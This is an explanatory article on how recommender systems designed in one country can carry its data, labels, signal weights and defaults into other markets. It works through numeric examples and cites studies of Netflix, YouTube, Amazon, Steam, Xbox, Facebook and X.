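# How recommender systems built in one country can carry its assumptions into other markets, and how to test for it

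## What a recommender system is and what it can carry abroad

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as songs, videos, posts or courses, for each user. Streaming services, social networks, online shops and news sites depend on them because their catalogues are far too large for anyone to browse. A platform usually designs and tunes its system in one country, launches it there, and later runs it in many others. This could create a home-country effect, meaning a difference in what users abroad see that would vanish or change if the company had built the system elsewhere. The system might favour films or songs from its home country. It might also give users abroad worse suggestions, wherever the items come from.

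A hypothetical video service starts and grows in country A, which is large and has a busy film industry. It then opens in country B, which is smaller and has its own language and a handful of studios. On opening day, the service has years of viewing records from A and none from B.

### From the catalogue to the screen

A recommender estimates a score for how relevant each item is to each user, and recommends the items with the highest scores (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021, *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*). Scoring every title in a huge catalogue with the best available model would take too long. In *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, Zou and Sun (2025) reviewed 228 papers on systems that companies had tested on live users. They note that a method that takes minutes to return results is impractical however accurate it is, so companies split the work into stages.

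*E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on industrial recommendation, describes the three usual stages of a recommender system. Candidate generation cuts a catalogue of up to billions of items to a small set of plausible ones. Ranking then scores this set with a heavier model, typically optimized for clicks or viewing time. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other purposes, such as variety, fairness and revenue.

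Suppose a viewer in B opens the app. The first stage selects a few hundred titles, the second predicts how likely the viewer is to play and finish each one, and the last breaks up a run of five near-identical thrillers. If the first stage doesn't select a drama from B, the drama cannot appear, no matter how well the later stages would have scored it.

Written rules also shape what a recommender shows. According to TikTok's public account of the For You feed, the system chooses only from videos that have passed moderation. Models predict whether the user will like, share, comment on or skip each video, and the system combines these predictions into one score and sorts by it. It then replaces videos that are too similar to those next to them. It also applies rules, one of which ensures that a feed includes creators from the user's own region. A preference about countries can therefore come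 from an explicit decision as well as from data. TikTok's rule favours local content, meaning items from the user's own country or, in some studies, in that country's language.

### What the scores rest on

Most platforms rely at least in part on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of users with similar histories. TikTok explains that if someone else engaged with the same two videos as you, the system may predict that you will enjoy a third video that person also engaged with. YouTube and Netflix describe the same principle in their help pages. A film's country of origin can still affect the recommendations, even though the method needs no information about it. A viewer in country B who watches two thrillers from country A resembles thousands of viewers in A, and the third thriller those people watched is very probably from A too.

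Recommender systems use engagement signals, which are recorded actions treated as indirect evidence of what people like. YouTube counts more than 80 billion such signals a day, including watch and search history, likes, dislikes and "not interested" taps. It also surveys viewers because it considers satisfaction different from watch time. Which signals matter depends on the business. Zou and Sun note that shops care about purchases, while video, news and music services mostly aim at clicks, time spent and return visits.

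A cold start occurs when the system has little or no data about a new user or item. Collaborative filtering then has no behaviour to work from, so new items can stay underexposed for long periods. Netflix asks new members to choose a few titles they like, and members who skip this step begin with a "diverse and popular" selection. On opening day in country B, every viewer and every local film is new to the system, so the "popular" titles can only be those popular in country A, unless the engineers decide otherwise.

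Popularity bias makes this worse. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) distinguish several meanings of the term in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*. Some researchers mean that the recommended items are popular in absolute terms, others that recommendations are concentrated on a few items. The most useful definition for comparing countries is that a model has popularity bias if it recommends already popular items more than users' own histories warrant. By that definition, a model that recommends only blockbusters is biased for a viewer in B who splits the week between blockbusters and small local dramas, but not for one who has always watched blockbusters.

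Recommendations also change the data from which the next model learns, creating a feedback loop. Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) simulated such a loop in *Oh, Behave!*, using listening records from the music site Last.fm. They trained a model, had it recommend ten tracks to each user, and added one of the ten to that user's history, slightly favoring higher-ranked tracks. Then they retrained the model on the enlarged data and repeated the process, for a hundred rounds in total. By the end, most of the six models tested recommended a smaller share of local music than users had originally listened to. The simulated listeners never looked for songs on their own, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much real people's own choices might counteract the loop.

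### What can travel with the system

The most visible thing a system can carry from A to B is exposure for A's content, meaning the attention that a provider, such as a studio or an artist, can expect from recommendations. Position in a list matters a great deal because, as Pitoura and colleagues stress, people tend to consider only the first few items. If films from A occupy the top row in B, B's studios lose exposure, even though viewers may be content. Schirmer and colleagues add that platforms typically pay creators according to how much people consume their work, so lost exposure means lost income.

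Home-market assumptions about what signals and labels mean are harder to see. Engineers in A may have concluded, from good evidence in A, that abandoning a film after ten minutes means disliking it. *Recommending for the World*, a talk by Netflix engineers from the time of the company's global launch, pointed out that people can typically enjoy a video only if it has audio or subtitles in a language they understand. A viewer in B who abandons a film because it lacks subtitles they understand produces the same data as a bored viewer in A. Labels can also mean different things in different markets. Staff may assign the category "family film" to a different set of titles than parents in B would.

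Users elsewhere may also get less accurate recommendations. In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) used data on the favourite artists of about 359,000 Last.fm users. They hid a fifth of each test user's artists and checked how well a standard model could recover them. The model did better for users from countries with more users in the data. Developers who judge a model by its average over all users can easily miss this, because the largest groups dominate the average. The Netflix engineers acknowledged that, with so many countries and languages, it was hard to tell when an algorithm was doing badly for some subset of their members. Accuracy is also a separate problem from exposure, since a viewer in B might see only films from B and still get bad recommendations.

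Finally, the safeguards are the filters and human reviewers that keep harmful material out of the pool. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used figures that EU law requires platforms to publish. It found that, relative to the amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% of the moderators that English had on YouTube, and 7.5% on Twitter/X. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) simulated the effect of reported staffing levels, using 540,000 labelled tweets from a single day in September 2022. In the simulation, those levels meaningfully reduced exposure to hate speech in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated".

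The home language is not always the best protected. Automatic detection was particularly poor for non-European languages, but it was also worse for English than for several other European languages. YouTube had proportionally more moderators for other European languages than for English. Tonneau and colleagues also checked which hateful tweets had disappeared after five months and found no link to language, although their sample could only have revealed large differences. The simulation describes what the staffing could achieve, but Twitter's actual enforcement was weak throughout.

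### Four explanations for the same screen

Suppose a researcher opens an account in B and finds that seven of the first ten titles come from A. This has at least four possible explanations.

One source of a recommender system's assumptions is its builders' home country. Engineers in country A chose the objectives, labels and default settings, and tested them on viewers there. If a team in country B had done this work with the same data, the screen would look different.

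Another is the size of each market in the data. If A supplies nine tenths of the viewing records, its habits will dominate the model whoever wrote the code. When Neophytou and colleagues sorted countries by GDP, the trend they had found for user numbers did not appear, which suggests that representation in the data matters more than wealth. In Lesota and colleagues' simulation, tracks from countries other than the United States seemed to be replacing local music, so they suspected that local music declined because its share was low to begin with. Both teams found skews using publicly available algorithms, largely with default settings, that no platform's engineers had tuned for a home audience. This is fairly strong evidence that uneven data can be enough to produce such skews, although Last.fm's records may themselves reflect what the site and other services had promoted.

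However, the effects of who built a system and of market size overlap, because a service that launches at home collects home data first. If A dominates the records only because of this head start, launching in B instead would have reversed the imbalance, so it counts as a home-country effect. If A has ten times as many viewers, its data would eventually far outnumber B's wherever the company was based.

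A regionally dominant language is the next candidate. Many viewers in B may understand the language of a large neighbour that makes far more videos than B can, and the system may steer them to those videos. The favoured culture is then not necessarily the builder's own. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) found that YouTube, an American platform, favoured Russian-language videos over Kyrgyz-language ones in Kyrgyzstan.

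Lastly, people in B may want to watch films from A. When Netflix opened in 130 additional countries in 2016, it pooled data across all of them, and it defended this choice in *A Global Approach to Recommendations* with the example of anime. In one community of anime fans, Japan had more members than any other country, but still fewer than 10% of the total. The company argued that pooling helps most in new or small markets, where there would be too little local data to rely on alone. The example shows that people in different countries can share a taste, but not that the ranking in any particular country matched what people there wanted.

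There is also good evidence of demand for local work. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TV and SVOD series get more viewing time on SVOD* reports that works from the viewer's own country made up 55% of the viewing of EU content on subscription streaming in the EU in 2024. These works had a smaller share of the catalogues than works from other EU countries.

Demand is the hardest of the four to determine because of the feedback loop. What viewers in B watch this year depends partly on what the service showed them last year, so their viewing history is unreliable evidence of what they would have chosen under a different system.

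### Why a high foreign share proves little

Cinemas are a useful comparison because they show films without personalised ranking. US films took 62% of admissions in Europe in 2025 and European films 31%, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Asia drives global box office growth while European films hold strong locally* (2026). Distribution, marketing and taste can evidently produce a large foreign majority without a recommender.

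On streaming services, the imbalance between countries' works begins in the catalogue. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *US works dominate European VOD availability* distinguishes between individual titles and "presences", which count a title once for every catalogue that carries it. European works account for 46% of the titles on video-on-demand services in the EU but 32% of the presences, while US works account for 33% of the titles and 48% of the presences. If a service's catalogue matched the overall mix of presences and it recommended titles at random, about half its recommendations would be US works.

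Comparing viewing with the catalogue is more informative, but the result depends on whether "local" means European or national. Digital TV News' *30% of EU SVOD viewing time* summarises an earlier Observatory study of nine EU countries. US works made up a larger share of viewing than of the catalogues, and European works a smaller share. But in seven of the nine countries, works from the viewer's own country made up a larger share of viewing than of the catalogue. Neither comparison shows how much the ranking contributed to these differences.

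The same doubt applies to the seven titles out of ten in country B. If 70% of the catalogue comes from A, the ranking may have added nothing. If viewers in B pick titles from A 80% of the time when they search for themselves, the ranking favours local films. If they do so 40% of the time, it favours films from A, though the cause may still be the volume of data from A or a shared language. The conclusion a study can support therefore depends on its baseline, the share against which it judges a result too high or too low. A low foreign share doesn't show that the system works well for B either, because a rule that inserts local videos can raise their number while the underlying model still draws wrong inferences from what viewers in B do.

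## How training data from a large home market shapes rankings elsewhere

In pooled training, a company trains one recommender model on data from all its countries. Training adjusts the model to predict past behaviour as closely as possible. Each recorded click or play normally counts once, so a country that supplies nine tenths of the records has roughly nine tenths of the influence on the result. Training a separate model for each country would avoid this, but a small country's model would have very little data to learn from.

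### Two films and a thousand viewers

Suppose the video service from country A now has 900 users at home and 100 in country B, and has shown all of them films X and Y. Users in A click X twice as often as Y, while users in B click Y three times as often as X.

| Click rate | A (900 users) | B (100 users) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film X | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Film Y | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

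The pooled rate for X is (900 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.56, and the same calculation for Y gives 0.33. A model that ranks by pooled rate puts X first for everyone.

The calculation treats users in both countries alike, and the figure of 0.56 is correct, since 560 of the 1,000 users clicked X. The ranking even looks good when the company measures it over all users. If each user sees only the top film, X brings in 560 clicks, and switching to Y in B would raise the total to only 600. But the switch would triple the clicks in B, from 20 to 60.

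Y would take the lead only if B supplied at least about 43% of the users. As before, the result counts as a home-country effect if A has more users only because the service launched there first. Otherwise, it is a matter of market size.

Giving both countries equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because both audiences would still get the same ranking. The averages would be 0.40 for X and 0.45 for Y, so Y would come first everywhere, including for 900 people in A who like it half as much as X.

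The model could instead take the user's country into account. But estimates from a small country are unreliable: if ten people in B have seen a film, one click moves its rate by ten percentage points. Statisticians deal with this by pulling the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, a technique called shrinkage. If the pooled rate counts as much as 500 observations, and *n* is the number of observations in B, the formula is:

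estimate for B = (*n* × B's own rate + 500 × pooled rate) / (*n* + 500)

With 100 observations, the estimate for X in B is (20 + 280) / 600 = 0.50, and for Y it is (60 + 165) / 600 = 0.375. X still ranks higher, even though the model now has data on which users live in B and what they clicked.

Y overtakes X once B has 288 observations, assuming that A grows in proportion so that the pooled rates stay the same. If users in B favoured Y by ten percentage points instead of forty, Y would not overtake X until B had about 1,300 observations. As a market grows, its rankings therefore start to reflect its strongest local preferences early and its milder ones much later.

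A neural network has no explicit number like 500, but the penalties that engineers add to keep it from overfitting to small samples have a similar effect. The right strength for these penalties depends on how much a film's appeal varies between countries. Engineers who choose one setting for a whole catalogue will tend to pick one that suits the typical film rather than a local hit.

### Why a new market starts with the home market's guesses

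Real systems rank thousands of titles and give each user a different order. Many represent each user and each item as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the data. The simplest model tested in *Market-Aware Models for Efficient Cross-Market Recommendation* (Bhargav, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas, 2023) multiplies a user's vector and an item's vector number by number, weights the products by learned amounts, adds them up, and turns the total into a probability.

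Personalisation weakens the effect in the two-film example. If someone in B has watched twenty family dramas, their vector will resemble those of other people who like family dramas, and the model may rank Y first for them without using their country. The pooled average matters most for people with little history, which includes everyone in B on opening day. The pooled rates are then A's own, 0.60 and 0.30, and the shrinkage formula returns them unchanged for B.

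Correcting these first guesses can take longer than calculated, because the example assumed that everyone saw both films. If X appears at the top of the screen in B and Y appears far below it, the service collects observations of X quickly and of Y slowly.

A related problem is that rare items get little training. Their vectors usually start as random numbers, and training improves them mainly through the records of people who chose them. *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and Marras, 2020) uses a common training method. For each item a user chose, the method draws ten random items the user did not choose and adjusts the vectors so that the chosen item scores higher. A film with 10,000 plays is therefore the preferred item in 100,000 comparisons, while a film with ten plays is preferred in only 100, so its vector will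 reflect the individual tastes of the ten people who watched it.

Real cross-country data can be just as uneven. In the records of electronics purchases that Bhargav and colleagues used from Amazon's national stores, the US store had 364,339 interactions, about twelve per product, while the Indian store had 2,015, about four per product.

Missing plays can also skew a model, because many algorithms treat an unplayed title as weak evidence that the user doesn't want it. This assumption fails when catalogues differ between countries. In a hypothetical example from the blog version of *Recommending for the World*, Netflix offers *Equilibrium* in the US but not in France, and *The Matrix* in France but not in the US. Nobody could have played both, so a basic model would treat the two science-fiction films as appealing to different kinds of people.

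The consequences for country B could be severe. Suppose 60 of its 100 users click a local drama that the service has no licence to show in country A. If the system counts A's 900 users as having chosen not to click, the drama's click rate is 0.06, compared with 0.60 if it counts only the people who could have watched.

Music that is mainstream in one country can look niche in global data. Bauer and Schedl (2018), in *On the Importance of Considering Country-specific Aspects on the Online-Market*, compared the listening of 53,258 Last.fm users in 47 countries with the most popular artists overall. US listeners were close to this global mainstream, while Finnish listeners were far from it and had their own mainstream. The Finnish artist Katariina Hänninen, for example, is niche by global counts but a hit in Finland. A service that recommends globally popular music to new users will therefore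 suit a typical American better than a typical Finn.

Users who get poor suggestions may also leave, so the model never gets the data that could have improved it. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) describes how this could happen in music streaming, where most users in China use Tencent and most users in the Middle East and North Africa use Anghami. If many Western listeners put Arabic and Indian music on the same playlists, Spotify may learn to associate the two in a way that listeners from those cultures dislike. Those listeners can choose a service that recommends their music better, which leaves Spotify with little data to correct the association. This argument about incentives does not measure how many people leave for that reason.

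### Few titles, or few recorded plays

Films from B can be scarce in the data because they make up a small part of the catalogue, or because they are plentiful in the catalogue but have few recorded plays. To separate these cases, Boratto and colleagues created 15 artificial datasets, varying a minority group of providers' share of the catalogue and share of the interactions. They trained the same kind of model on each dataset and added up the scores it gave to the items in users' top-ten lists. They then measured the minority's share of that total, which they call its share of relevance.

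The minority's share of relevance closely followed its share of interactions. When it had 40% of the interactions, its share of relevance was about the same whether it supplied 40% or 50% of the catalogue. If this holds for countries, licensing more films from B will not by itself raise their scores. The scores will rise only after people play the films, which they are unlikely to do if the service doesn't show them.

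In a real dataset of ten million film ratings, women had directed 6.0% of the films, but their films received 3.9% of the interactions and only 2.9% of the total relevance assigned by the algorithm. Boratto and colleagues repeated records involving women's films until they made up 6.0% of the interactions, then retrained the same algorithm. The films' share of relevance rose to 5.4%, so changing only the data closed about four fifths of the gap between that share and their share of the catalogue. Adding a penalty during training that pushed the model towards the catalogue share raised the figure to 5.9%.

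These groups differ by gender, and the result may not carry over fully to countries. The algorithm never used the directors' gender, so the same arithmetic should apply to any group with few interactions. But films from B have an audience concentrated in one place with similar viewing histories, which films directed by women probably lack as a group. A personalised model can pick up this cluster of viewers and recommend local films within it, even if those films do badly in the overall totals.

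Countries whose stores sell many of the same products can still have different buying patterns. In *Cross-Market Product Recommendation*, Bonab, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2021) collected data from 18 national Amazon stores. The Canadian and Mexican stores had the most products in common with the US store, yet purchase patterns in the three countries were not very similar. Those in Germany, France and the UK were much more alike. The researchers warned that a model trained on pooled data from several countries might recommend iPhones to Germans because Americans buy them, even if Germans mostly bought Samsung phones.

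### Netflix and YouTube in 2016

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, wrote that Netflix grouped countries into regions with similar catalogues and enough members to train on, and ran isolated copies of its algorithms in each region. At the time, the company was building a single global system with pooled training data to improve recommendations in smaller countries "without affecting larger ones".

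The company's engineers gave their reasons in *Recommending for the World*. A model for a single small country would have so little data that its results would be noisy. Regional models had more data, but the largest country in each region dominated them, so they were worse at learning the tastes of its smaller neighbours. The regions were also hard to maintain as catalogues changed, and every new region multiplied the number of tests the engineers had to run.

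Netflix's engineers argued for pooling data across countries because tastes cross borders. For a science-fiction fan, they said, the viewing of another fan on the other side of the world is a better guide than that of a next-door neighbour who watches food documentaries. Besides anime fans, Netflix pointed to members interested in food and health, who are a small group in each country. Pooling therefore helps people with unusual tastes in large countries as well as people in small ones.

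Pooling can also help a small country's film-makers reach viewers abroad. If the service runs a separate model in A, a drama from B starts there with no data. A pooled model has data on who liked the drama in B and can recommend it to similar viewers in A. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt described this as part of Netflix's mission, and wanted to show "the best French drama in Asia".

The engineers complained that a large country could drown out its neighbours in a regional model. But a very large country could do the same to the rest of the world in a global model. Netflix responded by giving the models more information, including the member's location, the film's country and language, and where the film was popular. A new member in India could then get different suggestions from a new member in Argentina. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also said the shared data would include which titles were available in each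 country. This addresses the problem of *Equilibrium* and *The Matrix*.

Press coverage made the change sound simpler. Morris (2016), in *Netflix says Geography, Age, and Gender Are 'Garbage' for Predicting Taste*, reported that Netflix used one algorithm worldwide and treated demographic data as almost irrelevant. The engineers, however, wrote that both local and personal taste mattered. They published no accuracy figures for individual countries, so outsiders could not check whether small countries had gained.

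*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes YouTube's system. According to a reader's guide, *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), the neural network that selected candidate videos received the user's region and device type along with their watch and search history. For someone with no history, region is one of the few inputs available to such a system.

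YouTube also drew the same number of training examples from each user, so that very active people would not dominate. This gives users equal weight, but countries with more users still contribute more examples. X still ranks first in the two-film example, where every user already counts equally.

### What happened when researchers pooled Amazon's stores

The data that Bonab and colleagues released can be used to test the case for pooling data across countries. They hid one product that each shopper had rated and had a model rank it among 99 others. They ran this test for seven countries, first with each country's own data and then with US data added. The score, nDCG@10, is 1 if the hidden product always comes first and 0 if it never reaches the top ten.

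Adding US data raised the simplest model's score in India from 0.03 to 0.56. A different standard model reached 0.59 using Indian data alone, so much of the gain came from offsetting the simplest model's poor performance on a small dataset. US data made the simplest model slightly worse in France, Canada, Mexico and the UK. A model that combined both methods improved in all seven countries. Germany gained most, at about 0.05, while India and Japan, the two smallest markets, gained only about 0.005 each.

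The choice of partner country could matter more than the decision to pool data. Bonab and colleagues also tried meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to a new market from a few examples. For Japan, this method scored 0.32 when paired with data from the US, the largest available market. The combined model had scored 0.34 with Japanese data alone. Meta-learning scored 0.43 when Japan was paired with the country that had worked best in preliminary checks.

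Bhargav and colleagues used the same source to test whether a pooled model improves when given the country as an input. They gave each country its own vector, which adjusts every product's vector, so the same phone can have a somewhat different profile in Japan than in Mexico. The table shows the combined model's scores in three countries.

| Country | Interactions | Own data only | All countries pooled | Pooled, with country vector |
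|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4,485 | 0.172 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Mexico | 17,095 | 0.543 | 0.534 | 0.554 |
| UK | 44,515 | 0.449 | 0.448 | 0.460 |

Japan, with the least data of the three, gained from pooling even without the country vector. Mexico and the UK did no better with pooling alone than with their own data, and improved only when the model included the country vector. India, the smallest market, was an exception, because the country vector helped only the simplest model there. India's 2,015 interactions may be too few to learn a useful country vector, but with only 239 shoppers, the result could also be due to chance.

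*Dual prototype attentive graph network for cross-market recommendation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a newer design, which beat basic models in 34 of 39 comparisons when trained on all markets at once. Its results were strongest in larger markets such as the UK and Canada and mixed in smaller ones.

Researchers disagree about whether to limit the large country's share of the data. Bonab and colleagues got better results by drawing equal numbers of examples from two countries than by combining all the data from both. Bhargav and colleagues trained on eight countries at once and found that using all the data worked much better for almost every country. One plausible reason is that cutting eight datasets down to the size of the smallest discards nearly all the information, while balancing only two discards less.

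None of these trials could include a phone sold only in India, because Bonab and colleagues started with products popular in the US store and then looked for the same products elsewhere. The trials therefore show how well pooled data predict which internationally sold product a shopper will choose, but not whether pooling pushes local products down the list. Testing that requires measuring exposure separately. In music, for instance, *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) found that training on one country's data alone could change both the size and the direction of the skew in local music recommendations.

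Netflix's and YouTube's accounts are now ten years old and are not a safe guide to how either company trains its models today. The more recent *In pursuit of authenticity* (Chalaby, 2026) argues that Netflix's digital architecture and its choice of programmes both help its shows find audiences abroad, and that commercial needs shape its search for local stories. This is consistent with Netflix having good reason to pool data across countries, but it concerns strategy rather than how the models weigh one country's records against another's. TikTok's rule about creators from the user's region applies after the models have scored the videos, so it can protect local content however unbalanced the training data are.

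## How labels, signals and default settings carry assumptions

Even a system trained on balanced data would keep some traces of its home country, because engineers still decide which labels describe a film, how much a like counts, what a new user sees first and when a change is good enough to launch. They usually make these decisions in the home country, using evidence from there. Outsiders can rarely see the decisions, and researchers have seldom measured how they affect rankings.

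### Labels

A video service uses labels such as "family film" to build themed rows and to find titles similar to those a user liked. The labels matter most for new titles, which have no viewing history. People assign some labels by hand, and a model trained on those examples predicts the rest.

In *Auditing Cross-Cultural Consistency of Human-Annotated Labels for Recommendation Systems*, Pang, Cenatempo and colleagues (2023) tested whether people in different countries apply the same labels to the same video games. They surveyed 5,174 Xbox players in 16 countries and nine languages. Players picked the games they had played in the past year from a list of 11, then chose which of 28 labels fitted each one. American men aged 25 to 44 dominated the sample, so the researchers reweighted the answers to match the actual mix of Xbox players. They left India, Saudi Arabia and one game out of the main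 analysis because too few people had answered.

That left 280 combinations of a game and a label. The researchers called a combination inconsistent if the estimated share of players who would apply the label varied enough between countries and was a majority in some countries but not in others. Fifty-five of the 280, about a fifth, were inconsistent. For one action game, an estimated 59% of American players would choose "high replayability", against 39% of Korean players. A majority vote would give the game that label in eight countries, including Germany and Brazil, but not in six others, including Japan. Players in every country agreed that the game was not "zen".

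Translation cannot explain all of these differences. Players in the US, Nigeria, Singapore and South Africa all took the survey in English, yet those in the US and Nigeria would apply "high replayability" while those in Singapore and South Africa would not. Players in Mexico and Colombia likewise differed from those in Chile and Argentina, although some of these countries may have been close to an even split.

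Wording does affect some labels. Pang and colleagues compared bilingual players who answered in English with similar compatriots who answered in their own language. Agreement that a certain action game made them laugh was 63 percentage points lower in English than in Polish, but 38 points higher in English than in German. The comparison included only 16 matched players in Poland and 26 in Germany, and the English answers came from volunteers in an Xbox programme, who may not be typical. Across all labels, wording effects were about as common for the consistent combinations (34%) as for the inconsistent ones (36%), so translation does not seem to be the main reason countries disagree.

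The researchers then trained one model on Americans' answers and another on everyone else's, and tested both on players from all countries. They compared F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. The second model's score was 7.7% higher. The American model predicted that about 55% of Koreans and 56% of Nigerians would call the action game highly replayable. The other model predicted 39% and 52%, much closer to the survey estimates.

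Part of this gain probably comes from giving the second model the player's country as an input, which is useless to a model trained on a single country. But the second model also predicted Americans' answers better. This suggests that the American labels didn't fail only because they reflected American meanings, since in that case they should have worked best in the US.

Pang and colleagues measured how well labels could be predicted but did not test any recommendations, so the effect on rankings is an inference. The inference is plausible because a Korean player who opened a row of "highly replayable" games would find at least one that most Koreans would not describe that way.

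A label may also carry assumptions from outside the home country. Pang and colleagues note that over 91% of the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, live in the US or India, and that companies increasingly send labelling work to low-wage countries. Google, for example, had English speakers in India label the emotions in online comments written in American English. An American company later checked the labels and judged 30% of them wrong.

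### Ratings

Users' own ratings raise a similar problem. On Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, each review either recommends a game or does not. *Deciphering the Babel of Play* (Yang and Xiao, 2026) draws on 17 million of these reviews, covering 2,000 top-selling games in 30 languages. Most games showed little or no systematic difference between languages. Yang and Xiao selected 24 games with notable differences and four with strong agreement, then had a language model sort 442,162 reviews by topic and tone. They checked a sample of its topic labels against the quoted reviews, and both judged 95% of them accurate.

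The reasons for low ratings often had little to do with the kind of game. The table gives ratings out of 100.

| Game | Low rating | Comparison | Main complaints in the low-rating language |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hollow Knight: Silksong* | 41 (Simplified Chinese) | 93 (average of nine other languages) | Poor translation |
| *SCUM* | 29 (Korean) | 88 (Brazilian Portuguese) | Removal of promised Korean support |
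| *Borderlands 2* | 10 (Simplified Chinese) | 77 (Italian) | New privacy terms |
| *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.: Shadow of Chornobyl* | 29 (Russian) | 85 (Ukrainian) | Almost every aspect, with political references |

Such ratings could easily lead a recommender to the wrong result. The low score for *Silksong* is useful at first, because the next Chinese-speaking player will get the same translation. But the recommender may also infer that Chinese speakers dislike this type of game and show them fewer of them. It may also keep ranking *Silksong* low after the studio has fixed the translation.

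Other gaps reflected differences in taste, which a recommender should respect. Yang and Xiao scored the tone of comments about the story of *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* from 1 to 5. English reviews averaged 4.91 and Simplified Chinese reviews 2.61. English-speaking reviewers praised the story's emotional force, while Chinese-speaking reviewers objected that a quest to save the world shrank into a family drama.

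People who feel much the same about a game may also differ in how harshly they review it. Indonesian and Japanese reviewers of *EA Sports FC 25* found similar faults, but the Japanese reviews were much more negative. Yang and Xiao saw this pattern in reviews in several East Asian languages, in line with earlier research.

Suppose players in country A recommend 85% of the games they moderately enjoy, and players in country B recommend 70%. A game from B with a mostly local audience will score about 70, while an equally enjoyable game from A will score about 85. A shop that sorts by score will put A's game first in both countries. Engineers can correct for this by comparing each rating with the reviewer's usual rating, but that would not help with *Silksong*, because players rated it unusually low for a specific reason.

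Yang and Xiao studied ratings and did not examine what Steam recommends, so these effects on rankings are also inferred. Their groups are based on language, which only roughly corresponds to country.

### How much each signal counts

Most platforms rely more on engagement signals than on explicit ratings, so their engineers have to decide how much weight to give each action. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used internal documents to show that from 2017 Facebook's ranking algorithm gave an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", five times the weight of a like.

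The effect of a weight also depends on how often people use the signal. Reason magazine (2021) noted that users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so love reactions contributed about 25 times as many points. Angry reactions still caused problems because they were concentrated on certain posts. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook's researchers found in 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. The company lowered the angry reaction's weight and eventually cut it to zero.

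An angry-face reaction can express anger at a post or at the injustice it describes, and the balance between the two could differ from country to country. A single worldwide weight can't account for that difference. Companies can also change their settings in response to events in their home country. Facebook had given live video up to 600 times the weight of other posts, and it capped this multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. If the cap applied worldwide, an event in Washington also changed feeds in other countries.

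The social network X, formerly Twitter, now publishes its weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the values that X released with its production code in August 2026, including these:

| Action by the viewer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
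| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

For each post, a model estimates the probability that a particular viewer will take each action. X multiplies each probability by that action's weight and adds up the results. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be large to have any effect. Some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, but the weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of reports and likes.

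The weights could suit one country's habits better than another's. Imagine a viewer in B who has a 4% chance of liking a news post and a 1% chance of copying its link. For a music clip, the chances are 20% and 0.2%. Counting only these two actions, the scores are:

- News post: (0.5 × 0.04) + (20 × 0.01) = 0.22
- Music clip: (0.5 × 0.20) + (20 × 0.002) = 0.14

The news post ranks first for the viewer in B, although that viewer is five times as likely to like the music clip. A viewer in A who is just as likely to like each post but copies links a tenth as often gets scores of 0.04 for the news and 0.104 for the music, so the music ranks first. Whether the ranking in B is a mistake depends on what copying a link means there. If people in A copy links to things they enjoy, while people in B send doubtful news to relatives to ask whether it is true, a weight that works in A will rank doubtful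 news too high in B.

Some fixed settings might favour small countries. X's code includes a boost for little-known authors, with a limit of 1,000 followers. In a small country, more of the established authors would fall below that limit.

These effects are inferred, because the weights alone don't show how different weights would change the order of posts in any country. The weights also go out of date quickly. After an earlier release in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms adjust such weights often. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two more changes to X's ranking in October 2026.

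### What users see before they choose

Defaults matter because many people never change them. Suppose the video service's app opens in A's language when someone in B installs it, because nobody has translated it yet. The viewer understands enough to use it and doesn't change the setting. If the model treats the interface language as a sign of what she wants to watch, it will recommend titles in A's language. She will play some of them, and her history will then appear to confirm the guess.

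The list of titles that a service asks new members to choose from can have a similar effect. If a sign-up screen in B shows thirty films, all from A, a fan of B's own dramas has no way to express that preference. She may pick three thrillers from A and then get more of the same. A list put together by local staff would give her a different start. Language models that make recommendations also have defaults, in the answers they give when a user doesn't mention a country.

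Many platforms also detect the language of each item automatically. X's May 2026 description of its code includes a step that attaches language codes to candidate posts, some of which come from a worldwide pool. Automatic detection tends to be less reliable for short texts, mixed-language texts and languages with little training material. Suppose a platform shows people only posts in their own language, and its detector recognises 95% of posts in A's language but 70% of those in B's. The platform would exclude 30% of posts in B's language before ranking begins, compared with 5% of those in A's.

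These three effects are inferences from how recommenders work. A platform could measure them by changing one default for a random half of its new users in B and comparing what the two groups see a few weeks later.

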